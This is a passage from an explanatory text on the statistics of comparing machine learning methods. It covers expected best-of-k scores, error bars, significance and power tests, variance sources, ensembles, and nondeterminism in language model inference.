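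Removing the bias raises the variance because the unbiased estimate gives more weight to the best run. In the example with k equal to 5, B's best run has a weight of 0.50 without replacement and 0.41 with it. If that run had scored 91.4 by luck instead of 90.4, the unbiased estimate would have risen by 0.50 points and the biased one by 0.41. Dodge and colleagues also tried a third set of weights, which counts groups with repeats but ignores the order of the draws. The best run then has a weight of 0.36, and B's estimate is 89.80. Of the three versions, this one is the least sensitive to one lucky run and has the largest bias.

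In simulations with 30 runs, the original estimate had the lowest mean squared error of the three. Dodge and colleagues then tested how often each estimate would lead to choosing the wrong model. They trained a neural network and a simpler linear model 100 times each with random settings, and all three estimates put the neural network ahead. When they compared the models again using samples of 15 to 30 runs, the unbiased estimate put the linear model ahead more often than the other two did, so they recommend the original.

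That test used k equal to m, the least favourable case for the unbiased estimate, which then puts all its weight on the top run and is simply the best score observed. The result is a good reason not to estimate the best of 20 from 20 runs, but it is little evidence about estimating the best of five from 50. With all 100 runs, the three curves looked roughly the same. A team with many times more runs than k can use either formula; otherwise, having too few runs is a more serious problem than the choice of formula.

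### How many runs the estimate needs

In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) took 25 runs each of the two document classifiers that Tang and colleagues had used. The LSTM overtook the simpler network after 20 trials by the biased estimate and after 13 by the unbiased one. In a second sample of 25 runs each, the LSTM never overtook it by either estimate, so the result depended much more on which runs were sampled than on which formula was used.

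The estimate therefore needs an error bar, but the usual method, the bootstrap, is unreliable here. It resamples the observed runs, so it can never produce a score above the best of them, while new runs could. Tang and colleagues used it to build 95 per cent intervals from 50 runs, and by k = 20 the intervals contained the true value only about 70 per cent of the time.

Lourie and colleagues instead put limits on the distribution F for a single run, using a method that works for any continuous distribution. Raising those limits to the power k gives limits for the best of k. They prefer the median best score to the mean, because a tiny chance of an extreme score can shift the mean but hardly affects the median. The median best of k is the score at which F equals 0.5 to the power 1/k. For k = 5, F is 0.87 at the median, so with ten runs the estimate is the second-highest score, which is 89.9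 for B and 89.4 for A.

At 80 per cent confidence, the upper of these limits was useful only up to a k of about m/6.25, so estimating the best of five would take about 31 runs. The ten invented runs are too few for any k above 1. The method can still settle comparisons when the difference is large. With 48 runs of each model, Lourie and colleagues found strong evidence at every budget that DeBERTaV3, a model for classifying text, beats the earlier DeBERTa.

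Assuming a shape for F can reduce the number of runs needed. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, assume that the average score falls away from the best settings like the sides of a bowl, and that the seed adds normally distributed noise. They trained 1,024 models with random settings for each of three tasks, including pretraining a 33-million-parameter language model, and the assumed shape closely fitted the better-scoring third to half of the runs. With 48 runs, the assumption-free limits became useless after k = 8, but limits based on the bowl shape extended past k = 48. The researchers choose by eye where the shape begins to hold, so two teams could get somewhat different limits from the same runs.

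### Who chooses k

Bajgar and colleagues suggest setting k to the number of models a user would train before picking one. They used five because their reading model takes about two hours to train, so someone could repeat the experiment overnight. They acknowledge that a free choice of k allows cherry-picking, but expect later papers on each benchmark to use the k chosen by the first. That might happen, but the first paper could still choose the k that favors its own model. In the invented data, A has the higher expected best score when k is 1, and B has the higher one for any larger k.

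A full curve removes this choice, but the comparison still depends on how the researchers measure the budget. In the sentence-grading example, one run of the neural network took 39 seconds on a graphics card and one run of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, so the same number of trials takes 25 times as long for the neural network. The comparison also depends on the ranges of settings searched. Any method looks easy to tune if the search covers only a small region around good settings, and people have had years to find that region for popular methods. Dodge and colleagues doubt that there is a simple way to make such a comparison fair.

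*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that avoids choosing k. Here the k runs are answers sampled from one language model, and the best answer is the one with the highest reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but two models with the same average can have very different chances of producing a rare excellent answer. The new method raises the expected best of k for every k at once, with weight 1/k, so a gain at k = 1 counts ten times as much as an equal gain at k = 10. This is equivalent to raising the logarithm of the probability that an answer beats a reward threshold, averaged over randomly chosen thresholds. On a task of locating items on a computer screen, the resulting model matched in 4 to 8 attempts the success rate that a conventionally trained model reached in 1,024.

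### Searches that learn from earlier runs

Multiplying probabilities to get F(x)ᵏ requires independent runs. Random search provides them, but many teams use adaptive search, where runs are not independent because earlier results guide the choice of later settings. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, used both kinds of search to tune programs that control robots and play video games. Tuning often changed which algorithm ranked higher, so the tuning budget matters outside language processing too.

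The rank weights would tend to overstate what a small budget can achieve if applied to an adaptive search. The good scores come late in the search and depend on the earlier trials, but the formula treats them as scores that any five-run search could have found. Bajgar and colleagues leave this case to future work. In their 2023 paper, Lourie and colleagues suggest that researchers use random search to measure how hard a method is to tune, and any search method to find settings for deployment. They add that Hyperband, a type of random search that stops poor runs early, also gives independent scores if the stopping thresholds are fixed beforehand.

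### From the development set to the test set

Expected validation performance describes the best development score, and Dodge and colleagues report no test scores in their case studies. Bajgar and colleagues' correlations showed that a rise in the curve carries over to the test set much better when it comes from settings than when it comes from seeds. In *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection* (2026), for example, researchers tried a grid of settings on 20 per cent of the data, and the development and test curves improved almost together.

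In the bowl-shaped model, a score is the quality of the settings plus noise from the seed, so once a search has found settings close to the best, most of any further rise in the best score is noise. For the image classifier in the 2025 paper by Lourie and colleagues, retraining with the same good settings gave scores with a standard deviation of about 0.12 points. By the formula for normal scores, the expected best of 100 such runs would be 0.3 points above the average for those settings. On the curve, this gain would look like progress from tuning.

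Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko (2026) found in *Beyond Foundation Models* that a very long search did not make up for poorly chosen candidates. They tuned models for tabular data and used synthetic datasets to find 200 settings that did well on the test data after selection on the development data. On 51 real datasets, choosing among those 200 by development score gave better test results than choosing among as many as 4,000 random settings.

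Bajgar and colleagues average test scores to avoid reporting a lucky development score. A team without a separate test set can get a similar safeguard by splitting the scores it has. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) analyses this method for answers that a noisy automatic judge has scored several times. With three scores per answer, the team picks the winner on the first two and records the winner's third. It then repeats this with each of the other scores held back and averages the three results. The estimate is unbiased for a winner picked on two scores, but Shah and Li prove that, without further assumptions, no calculation from these scores alone is unbiased for a winner picked on all three. One fresh score for that winner would give an unbiased estimate.

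Here too, removing the bias raises the variance. For two equally good answers with 100 normally distributed scores each, Shah and Li's formulas imply that any unbiased estimate for a winner picked on 99 scores has at least three times the mean squared error of reporting the higher of the two averages.

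## The average over runs, and testing whether one method beats another

When k is 1, the expected best of k runs is the mean. The mean is therefore the right summary for someone who will train a method once and use the result, and it is usually what researchers have in mind when they write that one method beats another. But a team can only estimate the mean from a few runs, so a claim about means needs a measure of how far off the estimate could be and a test that takes this into account.

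### What the mean estimates

The mean over k runs estimates the average score of all the runs a method could produce. Unlike the best score, it does not tend to rise with k. If one team runs a method 3 times and another runs it 50 times, the second team's mean will be more precise, but the two means will differ only by chance, so the teams don't have to agree on k beforehand.

The mean averages over only the factors that the team varied. If only the seeds differ between runs, it describes the method with one training set, one group of settings and one test set. It also treats seeds as interchangeable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* compared five seeds across two collections of language tasks and found none that was consistently better, although some practitioners believe that the seed 42 does better than others.

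### What follows the plus-minus sign

A result such as "88.9 ± 0.9" is ambiguous. The number after the sign may be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval. These are the three figures for ten runs of the invented methods A and B:

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | Half-width of 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.2 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
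| B | 88.9 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.65 |

The standard deviation measures how much single runs vary. If B's scores are roughly normal, about two thirds of new runs will land within 0.91 points of its mean. The standard error estimates how much the mean of ten runs would vary if the team repeated the whole experiment. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many such repeats, 95 per cent of the ranges would contain the true mean.

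With many runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which *Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals* (Gundersen, 2021) derives from the normal distribution. With few runs, the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate, so the multiplier has to be larger. Student's t distribution gives 2.26 for ten runs and 4.30 for three. If scores are normally distributed, a range of c standard errors either side of the average of three runs contains the true mean with probability c/√(c² + 2), which is 58 per cent for one standard error and 81 per cent for 1.96.

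Readers who assume every error bar is a 95 per cent confidence interval will often overrate the evidence. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a post by Stats for Evals, reports that developers who show error bars nearly always show standard errors. Even with plentiful data, a standard-error bar contains the true value only about 68 per cent of the time.

An error bar may also be computed across test items, in which case it applies to one trained model and not to the method. *Error bars*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, warns that papers are sometimes unclear about which kind they show.

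*Distributed Evaluations* (Cohen, Jordan and Croft, 2018) compares two networks that rank short texts as answers to questions, each trained with several seeds and scored from 0 to 1. On a collection of about 2,000 questions, the simpler network scored 0.592 ± 0.021 and a network with an extra training task scored 0.572 ± 0.060. Cohen and colleagues point out that the second network could look better with the right seeds, so they want papers to report the whole score distribution. But their table doesn't define the ± sign, and its meaning affects the conclusion. If the figures after it are standard deviations and the scores are normally distributed, a comparison of single runs would favour the network with the lower average about 38 per cent of the time. If they are standard errors, scores vary more between runs and that percentage is closer to 50.

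NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, now asks authors to state which of the two they report. Its checklist, which *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces, also asks which sources of variation the error bars capture, such as starting weights or the split between training and test data. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, dates this wording to 2024 and attributes it to "some unknown person's lobbying".

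### How many runs a comparison needs

Reimers and Gurevych measured how quickly the noise in a mean score falls as the number of runs, k, increases. They used the networks they had trained to compare a method with itself, averaged the scores of k runs under each of the method's two labels, and recorded the gap between the two averages. The true gap was zero, so any gap they measured was noise. The table gives the gap, in F1 points, that 5 per cent of comparisons exceeded.

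| Task | 1 run each | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English names (CoNLL 2003) | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| German names (CoNLL 2003) | 1.61 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Events (ACE 2005) | 4.32 | 2.41 | 1.93 | 1.39 | 0.97 |
| Events (TempEval 3) | 1.48 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The figures closely follow the square-root rule for standard errors. For English names, 0.83 divided by √10 is 0.26, which matches the measured value. Ma and Hovy's published lead over Lample and colleagues on this task was 0.27 points, so with ten runs of each system, a gap that size would be only just distinguishable from run-to-run variation.

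Ten runs would still be too few to look for such a gap. If the true difference were 0.27 points, about half of all ten-run experiments would measure something smaller and miss it. The chance that a test detects a real difference is its power. To detect a true difference Δ, each method needs about

k = (z₁ + z₂)² × (s_A² + s_B²) / Δ²

runs, where s_A and s_B are the two standard deviations. For a test with a 5 per cent false positive rate, z₁ is 1.96, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80 per cent power or 1.28 for 90 per cent. The English names have a standard deviation of about 0.30 points, so detecting a 0.27-point difference with 80 per cent power takes about 20 runs per method.

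The usual test for a difference between means is Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads. It divides the gap by its standard error:

t = (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A²/k_A + s_B²/k_B),

where m stands for each mean and k for each number of runs. For the invented methods, t is 0.3 / 0.293, or about 1.0. With ten runs of each method, t has to exceed about 2.2 to be significant. The confidence interval for A's lead runs from −0.36 to 0.96 points, so these runs can't settle which method has the higher mean. If the true lead is 0.3 points, ten runs of each would detect it only about 15 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent power takes about 75 runs per method.

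B contributes nearly all the noise, so extra runs of A add little precision. Running A 17 times and B 87 times gives the same precision as running each 75 times, with 46 fewer runs.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the same formula, with 90 per cent power, for their Greek fine-tuning. They would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points, but they could run only three. Three runs are also too few to plan an experiment with, because the number of seeds needed depends on the square of the standard deviation. Based on their three runs, the standard deviation could be anywhere between 2.3 and 27.7 points, so confirming the 6.3-point effect could take as few as 3 seeds or as many as 400.

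The number of runs needed also varies widely between tasks. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, the variance of accuracy over five seeds was 18.22 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.07 on a task about whether two questions mean the same. Detecting a one-point improvement with 80 per cent power would take nearly 290 runs per method on the first task and three on the second.

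Three runs can also be enough when the effect is large compared with the noise. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compared a new language model architecture with three alternatives, training each with three seeds that varied the starting weights and the order of the data. The new architecture had the lowest loss on held-out text, and its smallest reported lead, 0.0153, was nearly seven times the standard error of that gap. The paper correctly used the multiplier of 4.30 for its confidence intervals, and Welch's test gave p-values below 0.005 against all three alternatives. Only one combination of model size and training length was checked this way, because repeating every size would have taken too much compute.

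### Two meanings of "A is better"

So far, "better" has meant a higher expected score. Reimers and Gurevych also define a second sense, in which A is better than B if a random run of A has more than a 50% chance of scoring higher than a random run of B. This chance is called the probability of outperforming.

For the invented methods, one run of A can be paired with one run of B in 100 ways, and A wins 64 of these pairs if a tie counts as half a win. The probability that A outperforms B is therefore about 0.64. Someone who trained each method once would pick B more than a third of the time.

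Each meaning has its own tests. Welch's test suits expected scores, but it assumes that they are roughly normal. For the probability of outperforming, there are two tests that use only the order of the scores or the order of their differences:

- The Mann-Whitney test suits independent runs. It counts the wins over all pairings, as above. If the two methods were the same, 50 wins out of 100 would be expected, with a standard deviation of 13.2. A's 64 wins are about one standard deviation above that, which gives a p-value near 0.3, much like Welch's test.
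- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test suits matched runs, such as runs of both methods on the same split of the data. It ranks the differences within pairs by size, then compares the total rank of the pairs that A won with the total for B.

Rank tests need a minimum number of runs to reach significance at the 0.05 level, however large the gap between methods. If A wins all k matched pairs, the two-sided p-value is 2/2ᵏ, which is 0.063 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. Reimers and Gurevych therefore suggest that competitions collect at least six trained models from every team. The Mann-Whitney test needs four independent runs of each method, since its smallest possible p-value with three is 0.1. Studies with three seeds per method can only reach significance through a test such as Welch's, which assumes a shape for the score distribution that three runs are too few to confirm.

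The two meanings can conflict when scores are skewed. The mean of the three Greek runs is only 73.8 because one was so weak. A rival that scored 75 every time would have the higher expected score, but the Greek recipe would beat it in two runs out of three. Reimers and Gurevych describe this as a difference between comparing means and comparing medians, which isn't quite right, because a method with the higher median doesn't always win more often. If A's runs scored 81, 85 and 86 and B's scored 82, 84 and 89, A would have the higher median but win only four of the nine pairings.

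Both approaches passed the check that single runs and best-of-50 comparisons had failed. Reimers and Gurevych compared 25 runs of a method with 25 other runs of the same method on each of their seven tasks. Welch's test found a significant difference in 4.6 to 5.2 per cent of comparisons and the Wilcoxon test in 4.7 to 5.0 per cent, close to the intended 5 per cent. This was a fairly easy case, because the two sides had identical score distributions. The Mann-Whitney test's p-value is calculated by assuming identical distributions, so it is less dependable for methods like A and B, whose spreads differ by a factor of five.

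### A difference large enough to matter

With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes significant. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore added a second requirement: A should outperform B often enough to matter, and they suggest a probability of 0.75 as the threshold. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train both methods 29 times, in matched pairs.
2. Calculate the share of pairs that A wins.
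3. Resample the pairs with replacement many times, recalculate the share each time, and take the middle 95 per cent of the results as a confidence interval.
4. Conclude that A is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

If the lower end is 0.5 or less, noise alone could explain the result. If the whole interval lies between 0.5 and 0.75, the difference is probably real but too small to matter. Only the upper end of the interval has to exceed 0.75, so a method can pass with a win rate below that threshold. For example, a method that wins 20 of 29 pairs, or 69 per cent, passes with an interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.86.

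The figure of 29 comes from a formula for the number of runs at which a rank test has a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and a 5 per cent risk of missing a true probability of γ:

k = [ (1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 × (γ − 0.5)) ]².

The required number of runs is 29 for γ = 0.75, 93 for the 0.64 of the invented methods, and more than 700 for 0.55. The ten runs of A and B give an interval for γ of roughly 0.35 to 0.93, so the rule allows no conclusion. If the true γ is 0.64, A's lead would count as too small to matter even with thousands of runs, because 0.64 is below 0.75.

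Bouthillier and colleagues tested several decision rules on simulated scores modelled on five real tasks. Comparing single runs had a false positive rate of about 10 per cent and missed about 75 per cent of the differences that mattered. Their own rule had a false positive rate of about 5 per cent and missed about 30 per cent. A rule that compared the means of 50 runs rarely gave false positives but missed about 90 per cent of the differences that mattered.

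The problem behind that last figure was the threshold, not the use of means. The rule required a gap of about two standard deviations, the typical size of a published improvement, regardless of the number of runs. The standard error of a gap between two means of 50 runs is 0.2 standard deviations, so the required gap was ten times its standard error. If the scores are normally distributed, a method would have to outperform its rival in about 92 per cent of runs to have an even chance of passing. Bouthillier and colleagues note that a t-test avoids this problem by adjusting the threshold to the noise and the number of runs.

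### Which sources of variation to change between runs

Most researchers who repeat a run change only the seed for the starting weights. Bouthillier and colleagues also tested other sources of randomness on five tasks, two of which involved fine-tuning BERT on text. They repeated the training 200 times for each source while holding the others fixed. Drawing a new sample of the data for training and testing caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights usually caused less than half as much, and repeating the whole search for good settings caused about as much as changing the starting weights.

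The ideal way to estimate a method's average score is to vary every source of randomness in every run, including the search for settings. With k runs and T trials per search, that takes about k × T training runs. Searching once, keeping those settings and then training k times takes about k + T. For 100 runs, the first approach took 1,070 hours of computing and the second took 21, about 51 times less.

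The cheap way has a hidden cost. The settings suit the particular data split and seed used in the search, and every later run inherits whatever was lucky or unlucky about them. The runs' scores are therefore correlated. If V is the variance of one run's score and ρ the average correlation between runs, the variance of their mean is

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV.

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. If ρ is 0.5, the mean of 100 runs is only about as precise as the mean of 2 independent runs.

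When Bouthillier and colleagues changed only the starting weights, the mean of 100 runs was at best as precise as the mean of two ideal runs. When they changed every source of randomness except the hyperparameter search, including the data, it was as precise as the mean of 2 to 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. So a team can get a more precise average from the same number of runs by making the runs more different from each other. Single scores become more scattered, but their errors are less alike and cancel better in the average.

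Matching the runs of two methods reduces the noise in a comparison further. If both methods train on the same data split in each pair, a hard split lowers both scores, and its effect cancels in the difference. The variance of the difference is s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B, where ρ is now the correlation within pairs. With equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5, this variance is half what it would be without matching, so the comparison needs half as many runs. Scoring both models on the same test items helps for the same reason. The University of Edinburgh notes give the example of a model whose loss is 0.1 lower than its rival's on each of 1,000 test cases, which makes it clearly better even if the standard error of each model's average is 0.5. Sharing a seed for the starting weights does little when the two networks have different architectures, because the same random numbers then fill different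 structures.

### Splitting the variance by source

In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) analyse individual scores instead of averaging them first. They fit a linear mixed-effects model, which splits each score into parts. For a system that summarises news articles, the score of one summary is the overall average, plus an effect of the article, an effect of each training setting, an effect of the seed, and a remainder. They use the model to estimate how much variance each part contributes. To compare two methods, they fit one model with a single average for both methods and another with a separate average for each, then test whether the second fits the scores significantly better.

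Hagmann and colleagues applied this to a fine-tuning method for BART, a language model from 2019. The method adds a penalty that discourages the model from drifting too far from its pretrained state, and its developers had reported the best of ten seeds. Hagmann and colleagues first compared the best version of the new method with the best baseline. The new method scored higher, 44.41 to 44.09, on Rouge-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. When they compared the two across all 30 combinations of five seeds, three penalty strengths and two types of noise, the baseline scored higher, 44.15 to 42.21.

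The table splits the variance in the new method's Rouge-1 scores. The last column converts each part to a standard deviation in points.

| Source | Share of variance | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Article | 55.8% | 9.6 |
| Strength of the penalty | 15.0% | 5.0 |
| Seed | 0.7% | 1.1 |
| Type of noise | 0.3% | 0.7 |
| Remainder | 27.1% | 6.8 |

The reversal happened because the strongest of the three penalty values gave much worse summaries. This weakens the second comparison as evidence against the method, because a team that tuned the penalty on development data would drop that value. But the developers had presented the method as a way to make fine-tuning more stable, and its results depend too heavily on one setting to achieve that.

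Hagmann and colleagues summarise the split in a reliability coefficient, the share of the total variance that comes from the test items. It is 55.8 per cent here, which they class as moderate, with anything below 50 per cent poor and anything above 90 per cent excellent. The coefficient shows whether a single article would get a similar score under other settings, but it is a weak guide to comparisons between methods. A more varied test set raises it without making the method any more consistent. Differences between articles also mostly average out over a large test set, while the effect of a bad setting does not. The seed accounts for only 0.7 per cent of the variance, but that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, more than three times the new method's lead in the first comparison.

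The approach is most useful for finding out where a method works. The new method improved mostly on easy articles with common words, which made up less than a quarter of the data, and a single average would not have shown this.

### Averaging scores and combining outputs

A team can average ten trained models in two ways. It can score each model and average the ten scores, which estimates the score to expect from one run. Or it can combine the models' answers, for instance by majority vote, and score the combined answers. The second method creates a new system made of all ten models, called an ensemble. It usually scores higher than its members do on average, because models trained with different seeds make different mistakes, and the others can outvote a model that is wrong.

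Galassi, Lippi and Torroni report both in *Multi-Task Attentive Residual Networks for Argument Mining* (2021). Their networks find claims and evidence in a text and identify which evidence supports which claim. They trained an older design and a newer one ten times each, and tested them on public comments about debt-collection rules and on abstracts of medical trials. The table gives F1 scores for finding components and links in the comments, and for classifying relations in a test set of abstracts on five diseases.

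| Design | Comments, average of ten scores | Comments, ensemble | Abstracts, average of ten scores | Abstracts, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 47.75 | 52.14 | 60.31 | 68.35 |
| Newer | 51.57 | 54.22 | 63.47 | 67.66 |

On the abstracts, the newer design is 3.2 points better by average score and 0.7 points worse as an ensemble. On the comments, the best earlier system scored 50. The older design scores below that on average and above it as an ensemble, so whether the paper can claim an improvement depends on which of the two results it uses. The comparison would be fairer if the earlier system were also an ensemble of ten.

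An ensemble's score also depends on the random seeds. Galassi and colleagues average ten scores for each design but have only one ensemble per design, so we can't tell how much the ensemble scores would change with ten new seeds. Measuring this with ten ensembles would take 100 training runs per design. The 0.7-point reversal on the abstracts might not hold when averaged over ten ensembles.

In an earlier paper, Galassi and colleagues had trained the older design once and reported a score of 29.29 for finding links. When they trained it ten more times, the average was 24.99, and they concluded that the first result came from a "lucky" training. The same run had scored below average at classifying components (65.28 against 70.51), and the two differences nearly cancelled out in the overall score.

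Researchers who study word vectors have good reason to average outputs, because they want to know the average itself. They can't average the vectors, which point in new directions in every run, but they can average the similarity between two words. Antoniak and Mimno trained models on different bootstrap samples of the same science forum posts. One model placed "human" and "humans" second and third among the neighbours of "evolution", while another had neither in its top ten. Averaging the similarities over such samples gave stable results in every case they tested, and they advise reporting the variability along with the mean. According to nishkalavallabhi's summary of the paper on the blog *Reading Notes*, the variance settled after about 25 samples. With 25 samples, the standard error of an average similarity is a fifth of the standard deviation between single models.

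### Skewed scores, hidden failures and cost

The mean may not be close to the score of any run. The three Greek runs average 73.8, more than two points from the nearest run, and their 95 per cent confidence interval extends from about 63 to 85. The upper end is far above any score the recipe has produced. A symmetrical interval is misleading here because the scores have a long tail on only one side.

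The median, 76.2, looks more typical, but it leaves out the bad run. The mean includes the risk of a failure, which matters to someone who trains once and can't check the result. With only a handful of runs, a paper can list all the scores, which takes hardly more space than a mean and an error bar and lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

A small number of runs may contain no failures. If a recipe fails one time in three, there is a 30 per cent chance that three runs will all succeed. The team would then report a mean that is too high and an error bar that is too small. With ten runs, the chance of seeing no failures is below 2 per cent.

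Averaging over tasks or types of question can hide failures too. In the Greek benchmark's logic test, the model has to label statements as true, false or unknown. It scored 56.2 and 54.0 in the two good runs and 35.6 in the weak one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos traced one such swing to a single kind of answer. A change of seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised from 84.7 to 17.3 per cent, because it labelled them "unknown" instead, while its results on the other two labels stayed the same. They concluded that the model's tendency to guess one label had changed, and that it had not lost any ability to reason.

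The most serious objection to averages is the cost of repeated runs. A decision rule that requires 29 training runs is impractical for a frontier language model. A team can repeat runs at a small scale, as in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, but it then has to assume that the spread is similar at full scale. It can also get more information from the same budget by giving more runs to the noisier method, matching the runs of the two methods, and varying the data as well as the weights. It can skip careful testing when the gap is many times larger than any plausible noise.

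Skipping repeated runs can also waste time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos worked on new training collections for weeks before running a seed check that took two extra training runs. They write that the check "should have come first".

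## Repeated answers from one language model

People who compare language models today rarely train one. They send a set of questions to a finished model, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next even though its weights are fixed. A run is now one pass through a benchmark, which is usually far cheaper than training again with a new seed. Repeating the benchmark makes the score on its particular problems more precise, but gives much less information about how the model would do on other problems.

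### Sampling and temperature

A language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The program turns the logits into the probabilities from which it draws the next token. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the logits, token i has probability

exp(yᵢ / T) / [exp(y₁ / T) + exp(y₂ / T) + …].

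At a temperature (T) of 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. These become 0.58 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.35 and 0.15 at T = 2. The formula is undefined at T = 0, where programs use greedy decoding and always take the most probable token.

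Temperature affects how good the answers are and how much they vary. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. The best scores came at higher temperatures, where results also varied more from run to run. Temperature alone changed scores by up to 15 points, so two papers can report different scores for the same model because they used different temperatures.

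### Different answers at temperature 0

Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that the programs ChatGPT wrote still varied at temperature 0. The cause was disputed at the time, and possible explanations included rounding errors, unreliable processors and the design of the model itself.

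In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed. On some tasks, a model's best and worst runs were 5 to 15 points apart. On college mathematics, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and it never produced identical text in all ten. Longer answers varied more. When they ran a small model on their own machines, without the techniques that commercial servers use to save time, its output was identical every time, which suggests that the servers caused the variation.

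In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the blog of the American AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He traced the variation to the way servers group requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size determines how the processor divides up long sums, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. So the answer to one user's question can depend on how many other people are using the service. Willison (2025) quotes the post as saying that this also happens on servers without graphics processors. In He's test, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers. After He rewrote the low-level routines so that batch size no longer affected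 the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers were the same.

Rounding can have a large effect on a benchmark score. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, looked at BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In BF16, 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 comes to about 1.008 if the computer adds the two small numbers first. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, both small numbers are lost to rounding and the total is exactly 1.

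These differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On another machine setup, "have" was slightly more probable, at 46.65 per cent against 46.64 per cent for "know". The two answers differed from that token on. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning has many such near-ties.

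Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, the standard deviation of the score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, was 9.2 points in the 16-bit format BF16 and zero in a 32-bit format. For a model of the same size that doesn't write long reasoning, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.7 points.

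Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same DeepSeek model on the same 30 problems with random sampling, and its scores had a standard deviation of 6.3 points over ten runs. Estimates from 10 or 12 runs are rough, but there is no sign that setting the temperature to 0 made the score steadier. Computing in 32 bits would make it steadier, but it is slower. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes the problem as common in practice, so a score at temperature 0 from a commercial service is best treated as one draw from a score distribution.

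### Between-problem and within-problem variance

Suppose a benchmark has N problems, and the model attempts each one R times. Let pᵢ be the chance that the model solves problem i on any one attempt. The benchmark score is the average, over all the problems, of the share of attempts that succeeded. It can differ from the model's true ability for two reasons:

- The benchmark may contain unusually easy or hard problems. The size of this effect depends on the between-problem variance, σ_b², which is the variance of pᵢ across all problems of that kind.
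- The model may be lucky or unlucky on the problems it gets. One attempt at problem i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the mean within-problem variance, μ_w, is the average of this over the problems.

Averaging R attempts divides the second variance by R and leaves the first unchanged. The two add up, and averaging over N independent problems divides the total by N:

variance of the score = (σ_b² + μ_w/R) / N.

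Suppose a model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark of 100 problems, with σ_b² = 0.187 and μ_w = 0.063. A model would have almost exactly these values if it always solved three eighths of the problems, never solved another three eighths, and had an even chance of solving each of the rest. The standard error is the square root of the variance. The last column leaves out σ_b² because it is for a fixed set of problems.

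| Attempts per problem | Standard error for new problems of the same kind (points) | Standard error for these 100 problems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 4.3 | 0 |

The last column applies to a company that wants to know whether last week's update changed the model's results on its own list of 100 test cases. Five attempts per problem reduce that standard error by more than half. The middle column applies to someone choosing a model for programming work, because that work will consist of other problems. Five attempts per problem reduce this standard error by only a tenth, and no number of attempts can bring it below 4.3 points. Collecting the same number of answers from 500 different problems, one for each, would reduce it to 2.2 points.

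Treating the 500 answers from five attempts as independent results gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which is half the correct figure for new problems and twice the correct figure for the fixed set.

With one attempt per problem, σ_b² + μ_w always equals the score times one minus the score, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A single run therefore can't separate the two variances, and estimating them takes at least two runs.

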